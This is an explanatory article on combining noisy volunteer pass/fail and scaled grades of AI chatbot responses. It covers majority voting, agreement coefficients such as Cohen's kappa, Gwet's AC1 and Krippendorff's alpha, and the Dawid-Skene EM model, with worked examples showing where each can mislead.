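# Estimating the quality of AI responses from noisy volunteer grades: when aggregation models can be trusted

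## Volunteer grades and the reasoning behind aggregating them

People who build or study AI models often have humans grade the models' responses. A program can check the answer to a sum, but there is no answer key for an explanation of a diagnosis or a redrafted cover letter, so researchers rely on human judgment, much of it from volunteers. Volunteers disagree and make mistakes, so researchers try to collect several grades for each response and combine them, which is called aggregation. The simplest methods are voting and averaging. Statistical models, the best known of which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, use only the grades to estimate how good each response is and how often each grader errs. Whether those estimates can be trusted depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook, as an example with only eighteen grades can show.

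### Three volunteers and six answers

Suppose a chatbot answers six questions about tax. Three volunteers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, mark each answer pass or fail.

| Response | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Majority | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 3/3 |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 2/3 |
| 3 | pass | fail | fail | fail | 1/3 |
| 4 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 2/3 |
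| 5 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0/3 |
| 6 | pass | fail | pass | pass | 2/3 |

All three volunteers agree on only two of the six responses (a response is one output of an AI model to one prompt). Ana passes five, Ben three and Chloe two. Ana may be generous, Chloe may be harsh, or Chloe may be the only one who looked anything up. The table is consistent with either Chloe or Ana being right about every response. If Chloe is, the chatbot gave two good responses and the majority passed two bad ones. If Ana is, it gave five good responses and the majority failed one of them.

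### Who the volunteers are

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) defines volunteers as people who help for free and without obligation, which excludes students who grade as part of their coursework. It distinguishes them from crowdworkers, who do small tasks for pay on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and from experts, who take part because of their knowledge of the subject or experience with the task. People grade without pay in quite different settings, and the setting affects the data.

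Some volunteers are visitors to public comparison sites. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they chose comparisons because it is hard to hold so many people to one grading rubric. The site, now called Arena, had collected more than 82 million votes by the end of June (Arena, 2026). Each pair of answers normally gets a single vote, from the person who wrote the prompt, so there is no second person's vote to compare it with.

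Contributors to open datasets are more like the graders in the table above. OpenAssistant was a public effort to build training data for chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers rated messages on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and creativity, and several people ranked competing replies to the same prompt. The project gave volunteers written guidelines, points and leaderboards. The volunteers were not very representative of the public, as the 270 who answered a survey overwhelmingly identified as male.

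Citizen scientists, who sort or transcribe research data in their spare time, have left the longest record of how volunteers behave. They seldom grade chatbots, but their work shows how unevenly volunteers contribute. Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, followed 100,386 people through the first 180 days of seven projects on the Zooniverse platform. On average across the projects, only 27% of participants came back for a second day, and the most active tenth did 79% of the work. Votes on Chatbot Arena are also concentrated, though less so. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million Arena votes on models whose versions never changed, and found that the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of them. A few very active users also supplied a large part of OpenAssistant.

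When volunteers grade unequal numbers of responses, the habits of the few who grade the most strongly influence the overall result. Most of the others grade too few responses for anyone to estimate their individual accuracy well.

### Volunteers, paid workers and experts

Volunteers choose to take part and can leave when they like, which can improve the quality of the answers collected. *Quizz* (2015), a study of crowdsourcing through online quizzes, found that unpaid participants who knew little about a topic tended to drop out, while paid workers who knew little stayed and kept submitting low-quality answers, whether they were paid by the piece or by the hour. However, quiz questions have right answers, whereas someone who grades chatbot responses badly may never find out, and then has no particular reason to stop.

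Effort is harder to estimate. People visit comparison sites mainly to use AI models for free, and nothing rewards them for voting carefully. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) distinguish apathetic votes, cast more or less at random; adversarial votes, cast to push a chosen model up the ranking; and arbitrary votes, cast by sincere people choosing between answers that are hard to tell apart. They found no study of how the average visitor behaves, so they could not estimate how common apathetic votes are.

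The closest thing to a controlled comparison of volunteer and paid work is *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013). It used a task from Planet Hunters, a Zooniverse project in which volunteers look for the small dips in a star's brightness that a passing planet causes. The project's scientists had planted simulated dips in real data, so the right answers were known exactly. The researchers gave the same brightness graphs to workers on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each worker to payment per graph, per marked dip or per minute. In the main experiment, 356 workers reviewed more than 17,000 graphs.

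Volunteers and paid workers performed similarly overall. Precision, the share of marks that fell on a real dip, was 0.656 for volunteers and between 0.635 and 0.713 for the paid groups. Recall, the share of real dips that people found, was 0.518 for volunteers and between 0.454 and 0.497 for the paid groups. On the hardest graphs, volunteers had higher precision than workers on either piece rate, but on the easiest ones they did worse than workers paid per graph or per minute. Random assignment covered only the pay schemes. The volunteers had marked their graphs earlier, with a different tutorial and interface, so the experiment isolates the effect of the pay scheme much better than the effect of paying people at all.

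A second comparison found a much larger gap between volunteers and paid workers. In *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science*, Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues (2022) looked back at a project on wetland loss in Louisiana, in which people said whether an aerial photograph showed a given pattern, such as shoreline erosion. The volunteers' majority answer matched the majority opinion of subject experts on 89.6% of images, and the paid workers' majority matched it on 70.4%. Answering "no" every time would have scored 67.1%. The volunteers had cast many more votes per image, but their accuracy fell only to 86.5% when their votes were cut to the paid workers' number.

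Pay may explain part of the gap. Each worker received a flat $1.30 no matter how many images they labelled, and the researchers suspect that many clicked through without looking. When the researchers applied the Dawid–Skene model to the same votes, it raised the paid workers' accuracy by 12.5 percentage points but lowered the volunteers' by 6.7, so such a model can't be assumed to improve accuracy.

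Experts are also an imperfect standard. Chiang and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's visitors agreed with experts on 72% to 83% of comparisons, while experts agreed with one another on 79% to 90%. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers a similar site for questions about images, the corresponding figures are 72% and 77%, excluding ties. On tasks like these, visitors seem to judge much as experts do, with slightly more noise. But these are preferences between two answers, and two people can share a preference without either having checked a fact.

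### Majority vote and the mean grade

A majority vote gives each response the grade that most graders chose. It needs a rule for ties. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, counted a tied image as showing the pattern. With pass as 1 and fail as 0, the mean grade is the share of passes, and a majority vote rounds that share to 0 or 1. The two methods give the chatbot different scores in the tax example. A majority vote passes four of the six responses (67%), while the mean of all eighteen grades is 10/18 (56%).

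The mean also hides disagreement between graders. On a five-point scale, a response with grades of 1 and 5 gets the same average as a response with two 3s.

The case for combining grades at all is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose each of three graders is right 80% of the time and their mistakes have nothing to do with one another. The majority is right when all three are right, or exactly two:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

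The majority vote of three independent graders who are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time, and with five graders it is right 94% of the time. But adding graders makes the vote less accurate when each grader is more likely to be wrong than right. If a response is so misleading that each grader has only a 40% chance of getting it right, the majority of three is right 35% of the time and the majority of five 32%. Gandhi and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in the volunteers' votes. Accuracy improved little after the first five or ten votes, and on the images that divided people most, going from three votes to ten barely helped.

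### A response, a grader, a system

People who aggregate grades may be after quite different things.

One thing to estimate from the grades is the class of a single response, such as whether answer 4 is good or bad. Its true class is the category it belongs to under the stated definition of quality, if there is one. Someone who wants to remove bad answers from a training set needs this estimate.

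Another is a single grader's error rates, the probabilities that the grader gives each possible grade to a response of each class. Researchers put these in a table called a confusion matrix. Pass/fail grades require only two numbers: sensitivity, the share of good responses that the grader passes, and specificity, the share of bad responses that the grader fails. If Chloe is right about all six tax answers, Ana has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 25%, because Ana failed only one of the four bad answers. If Ana is right about all six, Ana scores 100% on both measures and Chloe's sensitivity is 40%. Any claim about a grader's accuracy therefore depends on a belief about which responses are good.

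An AI model's system score is the average, or some other combination, of the estimated quality of its responses. The score can be right even when many of the judgments of individual responses are wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 responses are good, and a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%. The grader passes 48 of the good responses and 12 of the bad ones. The pass rate is therefore 60%, which matches the true share of good responses, although 24 of the 100 grades are wrong.

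A method can also classify most responses correctly and still put two close systems in the wrong order. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) build their method on this distinction between classifying responses and ranking systems. They point out that when one vote decides the majority on a response, dropping one grader can flip the verdict and, if the systems are close, their ranking. They instead keep the uncertainty by giving a response with a 60% estimated chance of being good 0.6 of a point.

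### From grades to quality in six premises

To get from a table like the one above to a claim about quality, one has to grant the following.

1. Each response has one true class. Answer 4 either is a good answer or is not, and Ben and Chloe cannot both be right about it.

2. Graders use the scale in ways the model allows for. In the Dawid–Skene model each grader has one fixed set of error rates, which applies to every response of a given class. Ana may be as lenient as Ana likes, provided the leniency is the same on Monday and Friday and for easy and difficult questions.

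3. The data suffice to determine the error rates. There must be enough grades, with enough overlap between graders. The error rates must also be identifiable, which means that unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one possible answer. If "Ana is right" and "Chloe is right" fitted a million grades equally well, collecting a million grades would settle nothing.

4. Errors are independent given the class. Once one knows that answer 2 is bad, hearing that Ana passed it should tell nothing more about whether Ben did. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and the 90% figure for a panel of three depends on it. If all three graders made the same mistakes, the panel would be right 80% of the time, like any one of them.

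5. The inferred class is the quality meant. A statistical model sorts responses into latent classes, unobserved categories that explain the pattern of the grades. If the graders were all responding to a confident tone, the classes would separate confident answers from hesitant ones, and somebody would still have to show that this is the same as separating correct tax advice from incorrect.

6. Errors do not favour one system over another. Suppose a second chatbot also gives 60 good answers in 100, but phrases its bad ones so smoothly that the grader fails only 40% of them. Its pass rate comes out at 72%, against 60% for the first, with no difference in quality between the two.

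Researchers sometimes state some of these assumptions. Bonagiri and colleagues assume one hidden level of correctness per response and one confusion matrix per grader. Their proof that rankings stabilize as the number of responses grows requires a correctly specified and identifiable model. Their formula also multiplies the graders' probabilities, which assumes conditional independence.

A simple majority vote still depends on the premises. It avoids estimating error rates by treating all graders alike, which is sensible when they are about equally accurate but works poorly when only Chloe has checked the tax code.

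The argument for aggregation looks safest for transcription. One of the seven projects that Sauermann and Franzoni followed was Old Weather, in which volunteers copied out the handwritten logbooks of old ships. If an officer recorded a barometer reading of 29.86, the entry has one correct transcription, which is what the project wants to know, so there is little room for the inferred answer to differ from the intended one. Volunteers type what they see and have no scale on which to be lenient or harsh. Those who misread the entry also tend to make different mistakes, such as 29.36 and 28.86, so two people independently typing 29.86 is strong evidence that the officer wrote 29.86. Pass/fail grades lack this advantage, because two graders who are both wrong about a response necessarily agree.

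Anyone who doubts a volunteer's accuracy can check a sample of the transcriptions against the original page. If volunteers were comparing two handwriting-recognition programs, a wrong digit would look just as wrong whichever program had produced it. The weak point is the assumption that volunteers make errors independently. A blot that makes an 8 look like a 3 will mislead nearly everyone who sees it, so ten matching transcriptions of that digit are worth little more than one.

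## Agreement between graders and what it does not show

Without an answer key, researchers often measure how much graders agree, reasoning that people who agree must be seeing something real. Agreement is evidence that the grades are reliable, meaning that repeated grading would give the same result. Showing that they are also valid, meaning that they measure the intended quality, requires separate evidence. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement statistics, that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement.

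### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of responses to which two graders give the same grade. In the tax example, Ana and Ben agree on four of the six answers (67%), and Chloe agrees with each of them on three (50%). The average over the three pairs is 56%.

Some of this agreement would occur even if nobody read the answers. If Ana and Ben handed out their five and three passes at random, they would both pass an answer 5/6 × 3/6 of the time and both fail it 1/6 × 3/6 of the time, which adds up to 50%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. With P_o as the observed agreement and P_e as the agreement expected by chance,

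κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for anything lower. For Ana and Ben it is (0.67 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.33. Ben and Chloe agree on half the answers, the rate expected by chance, so their kappa is 0. All these figures stay the same whether Ana or Chloe is the one who is right about every answer.

### Finer scales, more graders and missing grades

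On a five-point scale, Cohen's kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts smaller disagreements less. A four-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap with linear weights and sixteen times as much with quadratic weights, so the same grades can produce quite different weighted kappas.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of graders. It averages the agreement over all pairs and calculates the chance level from the pooled grades. Ten of the eighteen tax grades are passes, so the chance level is (10/18)² + (8/18)² = 0.506, and kappa is (0.556 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.10. The formula requires the same number of grades for every response, which volunteer projects seldom collect.

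Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement. It is defined through disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the pooled grades fell on the responses at random. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two grades, so the same formula works for pass/fail grades and numerical scales. For the tax answers, alpha is 0.15, slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa because alpha includes a correction for small samples. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends alpha for crowdsourced data because it can handle missing grades and unequal contributions. But no agreement coefficient can be computed from ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, because each comparison gets only one vote.

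For numerical grades, researchers can also use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in grades that comes from differences between responses rather than from differences between graders or random error. James lists six versions. Some are unaffected by steady differences between graders. If Ana always gives exactly one point more than Ben, a version that measures consistency is 1, while one that measures absolute agreement is lower. Some versions also describe a single grade, and others the mean of several. If the intraclass correlation for a single grade is 0.40, the figure for the mean of five independent grades is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60/5) = 0.77. The single-grade figure can therefore greatly understate the reliability of the volunteers' average grade.

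### When most responses are good

Suppose two graders each grade 100 responses, in two different datasets.

| | Both pass | Only the first passes | Only the second passes | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mostly passes | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

In the evenly split dataset, each grader passes half the responses, so chance agreement is 0.50. In the other dataset, each passes 95%, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The observed agreement of 0.90 is just below that, so kappa is slightly negative.

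This makes sense because the graders of the second dataset never failed the same response, so their grades contain no evidence that they can recognize a bad one. They may still be good graders. Two people who each grade 90% of good responses and 90% of bad responses correctly, and who make their errors independently, agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of responses, however many of them are good. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the responses are good but only 0.25 if 95% are, even though their accuracy is the same. A team that keeps its graders and switches to a better chatbot should therefore expect kappa to fall.

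The same difficulty arises with AI judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside alpha and kappa because nearly all the grades on some safety questions are the same.

### Gwet's AC1 and the objections to it

The best-known remedy is a coefficient called AC1. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two graders agree on 118 of 125 cases but a close relative of kappa is −0.03. Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement in such data. In Gwet's model, graders know the right answer in some cases and flip a coin in the rest, so they can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and then they agree half the time. Gwet estimates the frequency of guessing as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of passes,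 so chance agreement is half of that, or 2p(1 − p). AC1 is 0.80 for the evenly split dataset, the same as kappa, and 0.89 for the dataset with mostly passes.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2p(1 − p) is how often two independent graders with the same pass rate p would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given level of agreement it rises as the pass rate moves away from 50%. If two graders each pass 90% of responses, they must agree on at least 80% of them. At that minimum, AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. Gwet also showed that AC1 comes closer than kappa to the true reliability, but Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet had defined the true reliability within the coin-flipping model.

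This objection is especially serious for volunteer grades. If two volunteers each passed a random 95% of responses without reading them, their expected AC1 would be about 0.90 and their expected kappa would be 0.

Experimental evidence also favours AC1. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars online. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which judgments were right. They assembled the judgments into 384 sets of 100 pairs and compared seven agreement measures with the true reliability of each set. Percent agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability, AC1 72%, and kappa and alpha only 31%. In the most lopsided sets, kappa averaged 0.04 although true reliability averaged 0.56.

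That is strong evidence against using kappa alone on lopsided data, at least when people's errors are guesses. The researchers defined true reliability as the agreement left after subtracting twice the share of pairs in which both people were wrong. This makes sense if people agree on wrong answers only by luck, because they then agree on right answers by luck equally often. The definition makes much less sense for volunteers who share a misconception about tax law.

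It is safest to publish all four counts, because no single coefficient shows the difference between the two datasets as clearly. In the evenly split dataset, 55 responses received at least one fail, and 45 of those received a fail from both graders. In the dataset with mostly passes, ten responses received at least one fail, and none received a fail from both.

### Three AI judges of medical answers

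Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, show that percent agreement can be misleading when one grade is rare. They generated questions from simulated mental health patients, had AI models respond to them, and used three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, as judges. The judges answered three yes-or-no questions about each response: whether it advised the patient to manage at home, whether it advised seeking care in person, and whether it advised getting a medical resource such as a lab test or a specialist referral. The average kappa between judges was 0.118.

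On the question about medical resources, each pair of judges agreed on 96% to 98% of answers, but kappa was 0.000 for both pairs that included Llama and 0.375 for OLMo and Qwen. Liu and colleagues explain that nearly all the grades were "no" and that the judges disagreed on which answers deserved a "yes".

The published figures suggest that Llama gave every answer the same grade, which would make its kappa with any other judge exactly 0. If Llama never said yes, then OLMo said yes to 2.4% of answers and Qwen to 3.8%, because those are the rates at which they disagreed with Llama. Given how often OLMo and Qwen disagreed with each other, both must have said yes to about 1.2%. These rates produce a kappa of 0.375, which is the published value. So OLMo and Qwen probably agreed on only about a quarter of the answers that either said yes to. The study had no reference grades (grades from experts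 or checked answers), so it cannot show whether OLMo or Qwen was more accurate. The judges were also far weaker than the best models of 2026, so their kappas are weak evidence about current AI judges.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Liu and colleagues compared their judges' agreement with a minimum kappa of 0.60, which they describe as one industry standard, and noted that many texts set the minimum at 0.80. Most such thresholds have little justification. The most widely used scale, by Landis and Koch (1977), calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch themselves acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, found that researchers in many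 fields still rely on arbitrary rules of thumb or do not address the question.

Whether graders meet a fixed cut-off also depends on how many of the responses are good. The two graders who are each right 90% of the time exceed 0.60 when half the responses are good but fall far below it when 95% are. The result also depends on which coefficient is used. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same data. On the Landis–Koch scale, their agreement would be moderate by kappa and substantial by AC1, although Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1.

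Small samples also make kappa uncertain. If two graders sort 100 responses into two categories and their grades split 45/5/5/45, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is roughly 0.68 to 0.92, which includes both "substantial" and "almost perfect" agreement.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Even a precisely measured agreement coefficient does not show whether the combined grades are right. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) argue in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate labels.

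High agreement is not sufficient to show that grades are correct, because graders who make the same mistake agree. Two people who are each right 80% of the time on a pass/fail question, with independent errors, will agree on the wrong grade for 4% of responses. Two graders who were always wrong would have a kappa of 1. More realistically, some items mislead nearly everyone. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which people marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones. Shared biases have a similar effect. Even when agreement is very high, the coefficient does not show which of the agreed labels are wrong.

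A panel doesn't need high agreement to be accurate, because combining many weak graders can give reliable verdicts. Suppose 25 volunteers are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and half the responses are good. Any two of them agree on 58% of responses, and their kappa is 0.16, which is slight agreement on the Landis–Koch scale. Yet a majority vote of all 25 is right about 98% of the time.

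Passonneau and Carpenter support this half of the argument with data on word meanings. Trained, paid undergraduates had chosen the meaning of a given word in each sentence from its entries in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. Across the 45 words studied, alpha among the students ranged from 0.02 for "normal" to 0.85 for "late", and it was below 0.50 for 20 words. Passonneau and Carpenter then gave sentences with the same words to 228 paid workers on Mechanical Turk, collected up to 25 labels per sentence and combined them with the Dawid–Skene model. For 42 of the 45 words, the model assigned a probability above 0.99 to at least 80% of its inferred labels. The students' alpha predicted the model's confidence poorly. Alpha was 0.55 for "add" and 0.47 for "date", but the model was confident about 94% of the sentences with "add" and 97% of those with "date". The crowdsourced labels cost $0.33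 per sentence, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels.

This evidence is weakened by the lack of an answer key to check the model's confidence, which the model calculated itself. A model that assumes independent errors can easily become very confident from 25 labels. If each worker is right 70% of the time and two meanings are equally likely beforehand, a vote of 17 to 8 gives the leading meaning a probability of 99.95%. If the workers shared a misreading, the model would be just as confident in the wrong meaning. For about half the words, the students' labels matched the model's relatively rarely, so at least one of the two sources must have been wrong fairly often. The arithmetic proves that combined labels can be accurate despite low agreement, but the study doesn't establish that these labels were accurate.

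### What agreement is good for

Low agreement is often the first sign that the instructions or the categories are unclear. In the word study, students and workers disagreed systematically over "meet": on 19% of sentences, the student chose the sense of fulfilling a want or need, while the largest group of workers chose satisfying a condition. The next version of WordNet dropped the meaning the workers had favoured. Something similar happened with "date". A team grading chatbot responses could look for similar patterns before the main round of grading. For example, if volunteers disagree over answers that are correct but rude, the guidelines probably don't explain whether politeness counts.

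Agreement also limits how well anyone can predict a volunteer's grade. Suppose 70% of volunteers would pass a certain response. Someone who predicts "pass" will match a randomly chosen volunteer 70% of the time, and nobody who knows only the response can do better. Two random volunteers will match each other less often, 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. More generally, if two random volunteers agree on a share A of pass/fail grades, no human or AI grader can match a random volunteer more often than

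(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If two volunteers agree 58% of the time, an AI judge can match a volunteer's grade at most 70% of the time. If they agree 82% of the time, the limit is 90%. The judge can match volunteers more often than they match one another just by predicting the majority grade.

The limit applies only to matching volunteers, and James cites a warning against treating agreement as a hard limit on AI models' performance. If most volunteers get a tax question wrong, an AI judge that gets it right will match fewer than half of them.

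## Inferring error rates without an answer key

With an answer key, a team could count how often Ana passes a bad answer. If the team knew how often each grader errs, it could work out which answers are probably good. Volunteer projects usually start with neither the key nor the error rates, but Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the correct answers and the error rates together from the grades alone. They had patient records in mind, where doctors often disagree and nobody knows the true entry.

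### The model

The Dawid–Skene model is an account of how the grades could have come about. Each response belongs to one latent class, such as good or bad, and p_j is the prevalence of class j. Each grader g has a confusion matrix, in which the entry e_g(k | j) is the probability that g gives grade k to a response of class j. A grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70% has this matrix:

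| Class of response | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bad | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Chance decides the class of a response according to the prevalences. Each grader then picks a grade at random, with the probabilities in the row for that class and without regard to what the other graders pick. The probability of all the grades in a dataset, known as the likelihood, is therefore

L = ∏_i Σ_j p_j ∏_g e_g(y_ig | j)

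where y_ig is the grade that grader g gave response i. For each response, the formula multiplies the graders' probabilities within a class, weights the result by the prevalence of the class and adds up the classes. It then multiplies the totals for all the responses. A grader who skipped a response simply drops out of the product for that response, so volunteers need not all grade the same ones. Maximum likelihood estimation means finding the prevalences and error rates that make L as large as possible.

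Medical statisticians face the same problem with diagnostic tests. In the documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language, the people who label data correspond to the tests and the items they label to the patients.

The number of unknowns grows quickly as the grading scale gets longer. Pass/fail grades require two numbers per grader plus one prevalence, or seven in total for Ana, Ben and Chloe. On a five-point scale, each grader's matrix alone has 20 free numbers.

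### One good grader against two weak ones

Given the graders' error rates, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a response is good. Suppose grader A is right 90% of the time and graders B and C are right 60% of the time, on good and bad responses alike. A passes a response, and B and C fail it. Half of all responses are good, so the odds that this one is good are 1 to 1 before seeing the grades.

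A passes 90% of good responses and 10% of bad ones, so A's pass multiplies the odds of "good" by 0.9/0.1 = 9. B fails 40% of good responses and 60% of bad ones, so B's fail multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and C's fail does the same. The result is

9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.80, so the response is probably good even though two of the three graders failed it. Outweighing A would take six graders like B, all failing the response.

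The prevalence of good responses also affects the result. If only one response in five were good, the odds would start at 1/4 and end at 1, so the probability that the response is good would be 50% after the same three grades.

A pass and a fail from the same person can also carry different weight. If Chloe is right about all six tax answers, Ana passes every good answer and three quarters of the bad ones. Ana's pass then raises the odds that an answer is good by a factor of only 1/0.75 = 1.33, but Ana's fail shows that the answer is bad, because Ana never fails a good one. A volunteer who grades at random gets a factor of 1 and has no influence. A volunteer who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as A, since their passes are strong evidence of a bad response.

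This result depends on the error rates being right. If A were right only 60% of the time, the odds would be 2/3 and the probability 40%, so the majority would stand. Without an answer key, the only evidence that A is better is how often the graders agree. Under the original error rates, and with independent errors, A agrees with each of the others on 58% of responses, while B and C agree with each other on 52%. In a set of 100 responses, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

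### Estimating both at once

Dawid and Skene found the maximum with the EM algorithm, short for expectation–maximization. It alternates between the two halves of the problem:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer key.
2. Estimate the prevalences and each grader's error rates by counting, as if the key were correct.
3. Use those estimates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each response belongs to each class.
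4. Count again, with these probabilities as the new key. A response with a 30% chance of being good counts as 0.3 of a good response and 0.7 of a bad one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

No round can lower the likelihood. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and the tax example shows why it is slow.

The majority passed answers 1, 2, 4 and 6 and failed answers 3 and 5. If we use these majority votes as the key, Ana passed all four good answers and failed one of the two bad ones. Ben passed three of the good answers, Chloe passed two, and both of them failed the two bad ones. The prevalence of good answers is 4/6.

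Only Ana passed answer 3. If the answer is good, which has a probability of 4/6, then Ana was right and Ben and Chloe both made a mistake:

4/6 × 1 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/12

If it is bad, Ana made the mistake:

2/6 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 = 1/6

The probability that answer 3 is good is 1/12 divided by the sum of the two, which is 1/3. The probabilities for the other five answers don't change. By the first count, Ben and Chloe never pass a bad answer, so any answer that either of them passed must be good. Ana never fails a good one, so answer 5, which she failed, must be bad.

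The second count treats answer 3 as one third good. This raises Ana's specificity from 50% to 60%, because Ana's only mistake now counts as two thirds of a mistake. Ben's sensitivity falls from 75% to 69% and Chloe's from 50% to 46%. Their fails on answer 3 are now weaker evidence against it, so its probability of being good rises to 52%. That probability reaches 92% after ten rounds and 99% after about twenty, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

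| Grader | Sensitivity, first count | Specificity, first count | Sensitivity, final | Specificity, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Ben | 75% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Chloe | 50% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

EM therefore estimates that Ana graded all six answers correctly and that five of the chatbot's answers were good. If Ana is right, the model has corrected the majority's one mistake. If instead Chloe is right because she looked up the tax rules, the majority was right about four answers and the model about only three.

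EM's result can depend on its starting point. Suppose someone starts it from Chloe's grades instead of the majority vote. The first count gives Chloe no errors, so Chloe's grade determines every answer and the key never changes. Under this key, two of the chatbot's answers are good, for a score of 33%, compared with 83% under Ana's solution. The likelihood of Ana's solution is about 2.2 times that of Chloe's, which is very weak evidence for choosing between the two scores. It is sensible to run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood, but with eighteen grades this mostly shows how little the grades can determine.

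EM also fails if every answer starts with a 50% chance of being good. It then estimates that each grader passes good and bad answers at the same rate, so the grades carry no information and every answer stays at 50%.

### Forty-five patients and five anaesthetists

Dawid and Skene tried the method on assessments of 45 patients before surgery. Five anaesthetists graded each patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic on a four-point scale, using a standard form about the patient. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020), the first anaesthetist read the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the others read them once. That gave seven grades per patient and 315 in all. The model had 63 unknowns: three prevalences, and twelve error rates for each anaesthetist.

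All seven grades agreed for 16 of the patients. For most of the others, one category clearly led, and any reasonable method would choose it. The grades were closer for patient 3, who received three 1s and four 2s, and patient 36, who received four 3s and three 4s. Dawid and Skene's estimates put patient 3 in category 2 and patient 36 in category 4, each with a probability of 1.00.

Two later groups doubted this certainty. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, refitted the data with prior assumptions about how often anaesthetists err. One of their priors made all wrong categories equally likely, and another made near misses more likely than large errors. Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, used a modified form of EM.

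| Method | Patient 3: category 1 / category 2 | Patient 36: category 3 / category 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the seven grades | 43% / 57% | 57% / 43% |
| Dawid and Skene | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Swartz and colleagues, all errors equally likely | 22% / 78% | 96% / 4% |
| Swartz and colleagues, near misses likelier | 52% / 48% | 60% / 40% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 50% / 50% | 73% / 27% |

The data contain too few examples of category 4 to classify patient 36 with confidence. Only 15 of the 315 grades were 4s, and seven of those went to patient 11, the only patient everyone placed in that category. The first anaesthetist gave 4s only to patients 11 and 36. Once EM puts patient 36 wholly in category 4, there are no cases left of the first anaesthetist giving a 4 to a category 3 patient. EM then estimates the probability of that error as exactly zero, so patient 36 can't return to category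 3. The same thing happened with the tax answers, where an error that a grader had not yet made got an estimated probability of zero.

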